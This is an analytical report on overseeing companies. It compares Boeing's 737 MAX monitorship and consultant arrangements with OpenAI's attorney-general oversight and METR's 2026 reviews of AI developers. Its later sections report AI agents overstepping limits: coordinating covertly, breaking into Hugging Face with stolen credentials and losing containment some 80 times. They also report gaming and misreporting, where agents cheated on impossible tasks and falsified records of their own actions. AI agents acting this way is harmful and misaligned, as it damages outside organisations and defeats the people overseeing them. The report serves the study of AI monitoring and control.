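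In November 2016 the MAX's chief technical pilot noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Neither man then told the regulators, and the manuals for US airlines left MCAS out. The software activated on both flights that crashed, Lion Air's in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines' in March 2019.

An AI developer could mislead a regulator in a similar way, by accurately describing a model halfway through training and not correcting the description after further training gave the model new abilities. A monitor's team would need to know which version of the model each of the developer's statements described.

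### Three years of reporting on itself

On 7 January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA and agreed to defer the prosecution for three years. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, about 70% of it as compensation for airlines. It also had to report regularly on its own compliance with fraud laws, according to JURIST's *DOJ announces multi-billion dollar settlement with Boeing over 737 MAX fraud conspiracy* (2021), but prosecutors did not require a monitor.

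Boeing did not appoint its first global chief compliance officer until May 2020. Under the 2021 agreement, Boeing had to review its controls with a focus on its dealings with regulators and airlines, so it wrote procedures for formal communications and trained staff to be open with regulators. This was a sensible response to two pilots who had concealed a fact. But Boeing also certifies to the FAA that every 737 MAX it delivers to a US customer matches its approved design and is safe to fly. The employee who signs relies on the factory's records, so fraud controls that did not cover the factory could not protect those statements.

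Relatives of the crash victims asked the court for a monitor in January 2023, when Boeing was arraigned. Prosecutors and Boeing both opposed the request. The judge in Texas, Reed O'Connor, ordered only that Boeing commit no further crimes while the case was pending.

### The door plug and the finding of breach

On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's term was due to end, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, but nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel to allow a repair and closed it without refitting the bolts that held it in place. Boeing could find no record that anyone had removed them.

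On 14 May the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement. Its reasons, which the 2025 agreement sets out, mostly concerned the factories:

- Between 2021 and 2023, Boeing's own risk assessments warned that doing assembly steps out of order could lead it to deliver an unsafe plane. Senior executives still put moving planes through the factory ahead of reducing such work.
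- Boeing received many reports that workers were breaking its rules for recording removed parts, and the FAA had taken numerous actions over the same rules since 2019.
- Mechanics and inspectors "stamp" a record to confirm that they have done a job. Boeing received hundreds of reports of improper stamping, and in April 2024 it disclosed false stamps at its 787 factory in South Carolina.

These were the prosecutors' conclusions, and Boeing hinted in court that it could contest them. But if the conclusions are right, self-reporting could reveal very little. Boeing's compliance department, which ran the anti-fraud programme, took no part in the risk assessments and so never considered whether work done out of order might lead to false statements to the FAA.

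A lawyer could have read the hundreds of stamping complaints and asked why they kept coming. A missing removal record is harder to find because the file looks complete without it. That work is better suited to an engineer, who can compare the plane with its paperwork, or watch workers open a panel and check whether they recorded it.

### The monitor prosecutors proposed

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, serve three years' probation and accept an independent monitor, according to the Justice Department's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024). The department would have advertised the job on its website, given applicants 14 days to apply and picked six candidates. Boeing could have met all six and struck out one. The department would then have chosen from the rest and told Judge Reed O'Connor privately, giving him ten days to raise concerns. Boeing would have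 had less influence than under the department's usual process, in which the company nominates the candidates.

Applicants to be Boeing's monitor needed expertise in US fraud law and experience as a monitor or with compliance programmes at a publicly traded company, but they did not need to know anything about aircraft. Read literally, the agreement required everyone on the monitor's team to have the same background, which would have ruled out most aerospace engineers. Prosecutors might have read it more flexibly, and they could have listed aviation experience as a preference in the advertisement.

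An engineer would have had limited work to do, because the monitor could not review Boeing's "design, engineering, or manufacturing processes and decisions", or whether the company had followed the FAA's rules. Prosecutors explained that the monitor should not displace the FAA. The monitor's job was to check whether Boeing's compliance programme covered the company's safety and quality work, as far as that was necessary to prevent fraud. The monitor could therefore have criticised Boeing for leaving compliance staff out of a risk assessment, but not for getting the risk wrong.

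The agreement called for at least three reports. If every stage had taken the maximum time allowed, they would have arrived about nine, 19 and 28 months after the monitor's appointment. Boeing could have built roughly 340 planes before the first report, at the 38 a month the FAA then allowed. The monitor had one faster route, for possible misconduct that posed a risk to public health or safety, which it was to report immediately to prosecutors and not to Boeing. Prosecutors could presumably have alerted the FAA, which could have grounded the planes.

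### The dispute over choosing the monitor

Some families opposed the plea deal, partly because of its terms for the monitor. They were particularly worried about Boeing's influence over the choice, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Execs Prioritized Production Over Quality, DOJ Says*. They wanted O'Connor to choose the monitor, receive the reports and be able to enforce the recommendations. Under the deal, Boeing would have violated its probation by failing to hire a monitor, but not by ignoring the monitor's advice.

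The families had also asked for Boeing to improve its safety programmes. In a letter that month, the Justice Department (2024) pointed to Boeing's promise to spend at least $455 million on compliance and safety during its probation. Boeing would have had to prove only how much it had spent. The agreement did not assign anyone with safety expertise to judge whether the money had made Boeing's planes safer.

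O'Connor rejected the deal on 5 December 2024 for two reasons (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, *Order*, 2024). One was a clause promising to select the monitor "in keeping with the Department's commitment to diversity and inclusion". Prosecutors told him that they would choose on merit and that diversity included having "a professional background other than as a former Department official". He was not convinced, because the government's definition of diversity also included race. He also feared that Boeing might discriminate when using its right to strike a candidate.

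The judge's other reason for rejecting the deal was that it gave the court too small a role. He wrote that the government had already overseen Boeing for three years, and that this oversight had failed if Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement. In Bloomberg Law's *Judge Didn’t Need to Cite DEI to Reject Boeing Deal, Experts Say* (2024), law professors said that he went further than he needed to on diversity. They had a point, since his concern about the court's role had nothing to do with race and, on its own, would have left the parties with a clearer problem to fix.

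O'Connor wanted the public to be confident that prosecutors would choose the monitor on competence alone, but he did not discuss what the monitor needed to be competent in. The agreement specified fraud law and compliance. The two sides argued at length about who might get the job, but the order does not address whether that person should understand how Boeing builds aircraft.

If the court had chosen the monitor, the reports would at least have gone to someone other than the prosecutors who had made the deal. According to ABC News' *The judge handling Boeing's plea deal asks Justice Department to explain its*, experts on corporate behaviour thought a monitor could improve safety more than the 2021 settlement had, provided that the monitor was truly independent and could take concerns directly to the court. But without an adviser, a judge would have had the same difficulty as prosecutors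 in assessing a technical report.

### The consultant who replaced the monitor

According to Fortune (2025), O'Connor extended the time for talks three times, then set a trial for June 2025. On 29 May, less than three weeks after the department tightened its test for requiring monitors, prosecutors and Boeing signed a non-prosecution agreement. Boeing admitted the facts but no longer had to plead guilty. In place of a monitor, it had to hire an "independent compliance consultant" for two years.

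| | Monitor proposed in 2024 | Consultant agreed in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who selects | The Justice Department, after Boeing strikes one of six candidates | Boeing proposes a candidate, and the department approves or rejects |
| Required expertise | Fraud law and corporate compliance | Fraud law and corporate compliance |
| Review of engineering decisions | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Scheduled reports | At least three in three years | At least two in two years |
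| Who receives them | The department and Boeing's board | The department |
| What the public sees | An executive summary of each report | Nothing, unless both sides agree, the department decides to disclose it or the law requires it |
| Recommendations | Boeing must adopt them or propose an alternative | Boeing decides, but must explain any refusal to the department |
| Period afterwards when Boeing may not hire the person | Three years | Two years |

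Under the agreement, the department may judge Boeing's candidate only on expertise in fraud law and compliance, a lack of current ties to Boeing and a promise not to work there for two years after the agreement ends. It cannot reject someone for knowing nothing about aircraft manufacturing, and Boeing has no duty to propose anyone with that knowledge.

The consultant also works more closely with Boeing than a monitor would. The two write a joint work plan for each review, and Boeing tests its own programme while the consultant observes, assesses and advises. At the end, Boeing's chief executive and chief compliance officer certify that the programme meets the agreement's standards. The plea deal had called for a similar certificate from executives but had also required the monitor to decide independently whether the programme was good enough.

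Prosecutors also removed danger to public safety from the reasons for the consultant to report directly to them without telling Boeing. The remaining reasons are the involvement of senior management and obstruction of justice. The consultant may still report possible misconduct to prosecutors at any time, and must do so immediately after concluding that it may be a crime. But a dangerous factory practice may not look like a crime, especially to someone who is not allowed to judge manufacturing decisions.

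The arrangement is stricter in one respect, because the consultant and Boeing must meet prosecutors at least every three months, while the proposed monitor's reports could have been up to about ten months apart. Regular meetings could reveal a problem sooner, though Boeing will attend them. The consultant can ask for a meeting at any time, including to discuss advice that Boeing has refused. If Boeing withholds necessary information without good reason, the consultant must tell prosecutors at once.

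Prosecutors justified the lighter oversight by citing improvements in Boeing's programme and the FAA's commitment to keep watching it closely. A year earlier they had said Boeing needed a monitor because it had not fully implemented or tested its controls. Ten more months of work may have changed that assessment, but Boeing had already spent three years reforming the programme when prosecutors found it inadequate.

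### The dismissal and the appeals

O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He said the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", but that he could not block it merely because he disagreed with it, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). Prosecutors had argued that a jury might acquit Boeing and leave it with no further punishment.

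A week later, families asked the federal appeals court in New Orleans to revive the case. They argued that prosecutors had broken a victims' rights law by failing to consult them properly. Thirty-one families supported the request, while Boeing's lawyer said more than 60 others backed the agreement, according to Yamat's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court to revive a*. The court ruled against the families on 31 March 2026. It found that prosecutors had consulted them adequately about the 2025 agreement and that Boeing's breach had made their challenge to the 2021 agreement moot.

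Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, protested in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that in December 2023 the same court had called their challenge to the 2021 agreement premature. His complaint about that agreement seems fair, because the court found the families too early while it was in force and too late once Boeing had broken it.

The court refused a rehearing in May, and its decision took effect on 18 June, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Only the Supreme Court could now overturn the decision. The consultant's two-year term still applies, and prosecutors can bring charges again if Boeing breaches the new agreement.

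### Who could stop an aircraft

The FAA responded to the door plug accident much faster than the Justice Department did. On 6 January 2024, the day after the accident, it grounded about 170 aircraft with the same type of panel until airlines had inspected them. Later that month it capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 planes a month. The Justice Department took 130 days to declare a breach and almost 17 months to reach an agreement that brought in an outside adviser.

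The FAA also put more inspectors in Boeing's factories and at Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselages. FAA Administrator Mike Whitaker told senators in June 2024 that the agency had been too hands-off and had relied too much on auditing paperwork. An inspector on the factory floor can see work done out of order and ask for the removal record while the panel is still open. Neither the proposed monitor nor the consultant could have done much about such problems, because neither was allowed to interfere in manufacturing decisions.

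The FAA's other advantage is that every new 737 MAX must have an airworthiness certificate. After the crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing's own staff issue these certificates on its behalf, so it could hold back a single plane with bad records without shutting the factory or going to court. In September 2025, it began letting them issue some certificates again.

The limit on production was effective partly because it had no end date. Boeing had to satisfy the FAA before it could build faster, and the FAA did not raise the limit to 42 a month until October 2025. For much of that time Boeing was building fewer than the 38 a month it was allowed, so the limit may not have constrained the company much at first. It became a stronger incentive as production recovered.

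An expert panel also examined Boeing's safety culture, in a review that Congress had called for in a 2020 law passed after the crashes. Its February 2024 report found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety and made 53 recommendations. Like the Baker Panel at BP, the panel had relevant expertise but no power to make the company change. Two days after the report, the FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan for improving quality that took account of the panel's findings. The agency was already limiting Boeing's production, so the company had good reason to take the recommendations seriously.

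But the FAA's record before 2024 shows that the power to ground planes is of little use without the right information and the will to act on it. In 2017, the FAA group responsible for approving the pilot training did so without knowing what MCAS could do. The group found out after the Lion Air crash in October 2018. The FAA told airlines to warn their pilots about the risk, but it let the planes keep flying until 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash.

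The FAA still depends on Boeing employees to do some of its safety work. In September 2025 it proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations that included interfering with safety officials' independence. An AI developer's monitor would depend on company staff at least as heavily, and would have no regulator like the FAA to support it.

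## OpenAI under two attorneys general

The attorneys general of Delaware and California have overseen parts of OpenAI's business since October 2025, though no regulator like the FAA oversees the company. Neither attorney general is a monitor, and the arrangement did not settle a criminal or civil case. It is still the closest existing example of lawyers overseeing a frontier AI developer, and a serious incident tested it within nine months.

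The attorneys general of Delaware and California have authority over OpenAI under charity law. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people, benefits all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's charities, which in OpenAI's case means everyone. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Both could have objected when OpenAI decided to reorganise so that its business could raise money more easily, but each agreed not to in return for a set of commitments.

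### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), those directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. If a rival were about to launch a model, the directors could not consider lost sales when deciding whether to keep testing OpenAI's own.

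The nonprofit's board also has a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how the company develops and deploys its models. The committee can require changes "up to and including halting the release of models", even if a model falls below the company's own risk thresholds. Monitors don't usually have that much power. The agreement called for a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

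The committee has real expertise. Its chair, Zico Kolter, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and another of its four members, Paul Nakasone, used to run US Cyber Command, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives the same safety information as its directors. Like Duane Wilson at BP, he answers to the organisation he oversees. Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

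The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same commitments. It also gives OpenAI a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who serve only on the nonprofit's board. According to Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures*, Attorney General Kathy Jennings said that one of the two, presumably Kolter, would be a safety expert and that she expected this person to report any issues immediately. Neither Delaware's published list nor California's agreement requires the expert to report anything to the attorneys general.

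### What reaches the attorneys general

Jennings said that her office would monitor OpenAI every quarter alongside California's. Delaware's published list provides only for advance notice of significant changes in governance, so the details of the quarterly oversight come from California's agreement:

| What OpenAI must provide | When |
| --- | --- |
| Meetings with senior members of the company | Every quarter, and more often "as needed" |
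| Meetings with members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee | Twice a year |
| A public report on progress towards the mission | At least once a year |
| Notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority | In advance |
| Notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for itself or a headquarters outside California | At least 21 days ahead |

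OpenAI must warn California three weeks before moving its headquarters to another state, but the agreement sets no deadline for reporting that a model has escaped from a test. Officials could ask for an extra meeting after an escape, but only if they knew it had happened. The agreement also doesn't provide for them to meet the Safety and Security Committee, only the senior staff who run the company and a different committee of the nonprofit.

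The nonprofit pays for California's outside experts only when they review the transactions that require 21 days' notice. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the restructuring, and neither office's published account mentions an AI engineer. California could hire an AI engineer with its own money, but the agreement gives its officials no right to inspect models, test results or records of what agents have done, and Microsoft's technical committee had far better access. California recorded that it was relying "expressly and solely" on what OpenAI had told it.

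The arrangement has one advantage over a monitorship. It has no end date, and neither side can terminate it without the other's written consent, so OpenAI cannot wait for the oversight to expire.

### Ten weeks in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The trouble had begun at least ten weeks earlier, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring. The coalition wants stricter oversight, but its timeline rests largely on OpenAI's own disclosures.

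OpenAI had meant the agents in its tests to work separately, but from 12 May they exchanged messages on an improvised board. A team at the company noticed that month but did not understand the significance. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking ability and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the hacking tests three days later. About 700 of some 1,200 agents then took part in a weekend-long attack on Hugging Face, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. OpenAI has software that scans models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests.

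OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible for the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had made it public. METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, later investigated how the agents had behaved.

It is not public whether the Safety and Security Committee knew about the earlier warnings. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation. The power to halt a release would not have helped, because the attack came from a test inside the company. The committee's approval right might cover such tests, but OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security".

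The committee had used its powers before. In 2025 Kolter declined to say whether it had, citing confidentiality, but he later testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model. At other times its requests for more information also caused delays. This is good evidence that the committee can slow a launch, but much weaker evidence that it can discover a problem that OpenAI's staff have not brought to it. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Microsoft's technical committee needed dozens of staff just to check documentation.

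By September, OpenAI had also not named the second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, though the deadline was late October. It had appointed two new directors, but each joined both boards.

### California's suit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced an investigation in September. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* dates his investigative subpoena to that month, while IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* dates it to October. The state's complaint refers to "subpoenas", so there may have been one in each month.

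Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court, and no court appears to have ruled on the allegations. The first claim is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safeguards and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The second claim is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people.

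The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose committee is supposed to oversee safety. Neither claim is for breach of the 2025 agreement, even though it names the same court for disputes. That may be because the agreement mostly settles who has authority inside OpenAI. The company could give the committee every power it promised and still run a badly contained test.

California Attorney General Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He has called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The figure is the company's own count, and IBTimes UK points out that it does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that briefly reached a forbidden website might count the same as a swarm of agents that broke into another company. An overseer would need a description of each case, and someone able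 to interpret it, to judge how serious the total is.

California says it has not received those descriptions. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents only in general terms. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the company's response to the attack "extensive and transparent" and said it had published detailed technical and independent reports, according to the Associated Press. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI published a great deal about Hugging Face and very little about the other incidents.

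OpenAI also replied that every major AI lab has the same problem. This argument has some force, since models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Four advocacy groups sued five developers over such incidents the same month, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). But OpenAI could still have handled the problem badly. Bonta's stronger argument is that OpenAI carried on after specific warnings, and Pusateri's quoted remarks do not address it.

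The state wants court orders that would change how OpenAI operates, the return of money gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court found one violation per defendant in each of 80 incidents, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000, while the nonprofit's stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion. The court could count violations differently and reach a far larger sum, but the orders would probably matter more than the penalties.

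IBTimes UK's list of remedies does not include a monitor or an outside technical review, and no published account of the suit seems to mention a request for either. But the complaint's title includes "other equitable relief", which is broad enough to cover a monitor. The two sides could also agree on a monitor in a settlement, much as Meta agreed to an independent auditor.

### What the quarterly meetings revealed

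The public record does not show when OpenAI's quarterly meetings with the attorneys general took place, who attended or what the company told them. Bonta told POLITICO in September that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He could have meant since OpenAI disclosed the incident in July or since some earlier point.

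The complaint suggests that the meetings revealed little about the other incidents. In November the state described OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control as recent, and it was still asking for details. Delaware has served a subpoena too. If the meetings had supplied this information as events happened, both states would have had less need for a subpoena.

The meeting schedule may have been part of the problem. Quarterly meetings, counted from the signing of California's agreement on 27 October 2025, would have fallen in late January, late April and late July 2026. The agents began using the message board on 12 May, and OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, so all of this would have happened between two meetings. Monthly meetings would have given officials at least two chances to hear about it.

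But whether the attorneys general heard about it would have depended on what the people in the room knew. In May the team that saw the message board did not understand it, and in late June the staff who investigated the suspicious activity thought the test could continue. A senior executive might never have heard about either, or might have truthfully told the attorneys general that staff had looked into some odd behaviour and found no reason to stop. A lawyer would have had little basis for challenging that answer, but an engineer might have asked to see the messages, or asked whether the software that reads the models' reasoning was switched on.

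OpenAI also has reason to be guarded in these meetings because the officials it meets can sue it. When Jennings announced the oversight, she told Delaware Public Media that she was "not shy" about filing a lawsuit. California's agreement has no rule like the one that kept the Microsoft committee's findings out of enforcement proceedings. After November's suit, OpenAI's lawyers will presumably review anything its staff plan to tell Bonta's office.

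## METR's outside reviews of AI developers in 2026

California and Delaware had legal authority over OpenAI but, as far as the public record shows, no AI engineers to help them use it. METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, was in the opposite position. Several developers let its researchers look inside during 2026, but it could not compel a company to show it anything or to act on its findings. Three of its reviews that year relied on very different amounts of access:

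| | Anthropic's case on automated research | Agents used inside four companies | The attack on Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What METR could see | One section of a company report, plus some unpublished material | The companies' most capable internal models and unpublished information about their use | Records of about 1,300 agents, and more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Period covered, up to | February 2026 | 16 March 2026 | 13 July 2026 |
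| Published | 8 May | 19 May | 26 August |

The review with the most material also appeared soonest, about six weeks after the period it covered. The other two took nine or ten weeks.

### Judging a company's argument

In February Anthropic published a risk report on how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. One section argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development was very low. The worry is that a model able to do research without people could advance dangerous technologies faster than anyone could prepare for them.

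METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on that section, unpublished material from Anthropic and information from an earlier review. For a March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had used its own measurement of how long a task the model could complete and early results from tests it had not released.

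METR wrote of the February section, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." This is a judgment about Anthropic's reasoning, and it leaves open whether the risk really was very low.

An experienced lawyer could have done part of this work, since lawyers are good at finding a missing step in an argument. But to tell whether the missing step mattered, the lawyer would have needed to know what Opus 4.6 could do.

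METR learned far more about the same subject when it had better access. For a later study of Anthropic, published in November, its researchers interviewed staff and saw internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Though wide, that range is an estimate of what was happening inside the company, which the May review could not provide.

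The May review did lead to written changes. METR (2026) published an original and an updated version of the review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update anticipated. This was quick compared with the six months BP took to settle its process safety monitor's recommendations, but rewriting an argument is easier than changing how a company trains or tests its models.

A review of one section of a document can miss problems that the section doesn't cover. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against help with biological weapons had not been running on 133 million chats with contractors, a lapse that lasted until April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). METR was unlikely to find this lapse while examining the section on automated research.

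The February argument was also soon out of date. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a post in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company first had "Mythos-class models" in February. Mythos was more capable than Opus 4.6, so by the time METR published its review, the section it had examined no longer covered Anthropic's best model.

Anthropic's next risk report, on 14 August, raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend) from very low to low. METR seems to have questioned the methodology again but agreed that the risk was low, according to a heading in the same post by thezvi that apparently refers to this report. If so, METR accepted the conclusion partly for its own reasons, which requires independent knowledge of the models.

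### Four companies at once

In February METR also began a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw written reasoning. The companies supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how quickly they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March.

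METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their unpublished facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

METR assessed each company as a whole and designed an exercise it could repeat periodically, regardless of when models are released. This schedule makes sense because companies start using models internally well before release. Anthropic, for example, did not make its Mythos-class models generally available until June, so a review triggered by that release would have started about four months after the company first had them.

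METR organised its evidence into means (the harmful things agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed against the company's safeguards). It had access to the models, so it could run its own tests of their capabilities and behaviour. It had to rely more on what the companies told it about their safeguards, although it had tested Anthropic's internal monitoring directly in a separate exercise.

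METR looked in particular at "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small ones but could not have made them very hard to stop.

METR expected this to get worse "in the coming months", but tentatively planned to repeat the exercise only in late 2026. OpenAI's agents started using their improvised message board eight weeks after the period covered by METR's evidence ended, and a week before METR published. The agents organised the July attack themselves, without permission, but it was not quite a rogue deployment as METR defines it, because OpenAI's staff had launched the agents.

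METR also tried not to invite conspicuous safety comparisons between the companies, which probably made it easier to recruit four rivals. But a monitor needs to know what a developer's competitors do to decide whether that developer's precautions are reasonable, and METR withheld that information after collecting it from all four companies.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July, eight days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, METR agreed terms with OpenAI for an investigation of it. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit that works on AI safety. The initial plan was for two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI then invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days.

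*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. The investigators had seven questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the design of the hacking test had contributed.

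None of these questions concerned the decisions of OpenAI's staff. The staff advised on 27 June, within the agreed dates, that the hacking test could continue, but the review did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation worked. California's lawsuit is largely about the staff's decisions, and a monitor would need to examine them too.

The terms also excluded the earlier message boards, the agents' further intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July and the question of how training had produced the behaviour. METR had called for a much broader investigation. According to The Decoder, METR wanted a full investigation to examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the company's planned remedies would address the cause. METR thought this might take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts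 sooner.

The extra visits made a large difference to the evidence. In the first two days the investigators received about 80 transcripts (records of everything an agent did and the reasoning it wrote), and then about 200 more. They got the full contents of the message board only late on the last day. They told OpenAI they could not draw confident conclusions.

On the second visit, the investigators tested how complete their records were by taking 15 messages about the attack from the board and searching the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, and a larger check put the share at roughly 30%. The investigators had therefore been studying a minority of the activity, in transcripts that OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion.

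For the last visit, OpenAI used a simple search to collect nearly 1,200 transcripts from agents that had used the board, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages. They found the exact action behind 93 and could not find an author for one. If 5% of messages had come from agents missing from the records, a random 100 would include at most one such message only about 4% of the time. The investigators could reasonably say that they now had transcripts from the agents behind more than 95% of the board's activity, though parts of many transcripts were missing.

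With nearly all the records, the team also corrected mistakes. Until the last visit, it thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects, when it was the name of an agent. The team also discovered that some agents had falsified small parts of the records of their own actions. If OpenAI had held to the original two days, the public account would have been based on less than a third of the evidence.

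The investigators were never able to use the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers had no access either.

Without the model, the team could read what had happened but could not test explanations for it. For example, an estimated 30% to 40% of the hacking tasks were impossible to complete in the permitted way, and Wijk and colleagues think this led agents to look for ways to cheat. With access to the model, the team could have tested this by giving it only solvable tasks and measuring how often it still cheated. An order appointing a monitor could require a developer to preserve any model involved in an incident and let the monitor's engineers run it under secure conditions.

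### Using AI to read AI's records

Three people could not have read the transcripts themselves. Many were several million tokens long. Even a transcript of one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At that rate, 1,300 of them would take one person more than 30 working years.

The team had AI agents do most of the reading, using GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells to the public. For each of twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents, the model went through every transcript, flagged relevant passages and rated their importance from one to five. Another agent read the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the others, then wrote up its conclusions. The investigators checked selected excerpts by hand.

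The team estimates that it used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. Three people working twelve hours a day for six days, each paid $1,000 an hour, would cost $216,000, so a monitor's computing could cost more than its experts' time. OpenAI also raised the team's limit on how much text it could process per minute tenfold. Without a right to that capacity, a monitor could be unable to read the transcripts in time, even if it had access to all of them.

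The agents made errors that the team took some time to catch. One left out a large amount of data when drawing an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed all the falsified records.

Some of the errors favoured the agents. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The summary the investigators received did not make clear that this was deceptive. When they asked another AI agent to review the case, it suggested that the summary might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading, so the investigators warn that their own account may be too charitable.

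The same model had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that it had lied to them, but they could not rule this out and doubted they would have noticed. Greenblatt later wrote that the analysis was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones. The analysis was well over a thousand pages long, and the team had little time to read the results of three of the twelve searches.

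Wijk and colleagues point out that there was no alternative to using AI in the time available. They think a competent person would have avoided most of the mistakes but could not have covered the material. The work was also much more reliable on some questions than others. For example, the transcripts did not record when each action took place, so the team estimated the times from clues in the text. It tested the method on about 139,000 cases where it knew the right answer, and the typical error was 12 seconds. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions as a check. A few estimates were still hours out, but the team knew roughly how far to trust the rest.

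Nobody had verified answers about whether an agent meant to deceive someone or how much its messages influenced other agents. Even the widely reported figure of 700 attackers relies on GPT-5.6 Sol's classification of the transcripts. The figure is probably about right, since participation was obvious in most cases, but a prosecutor would need people to check a random sample before using it in court.

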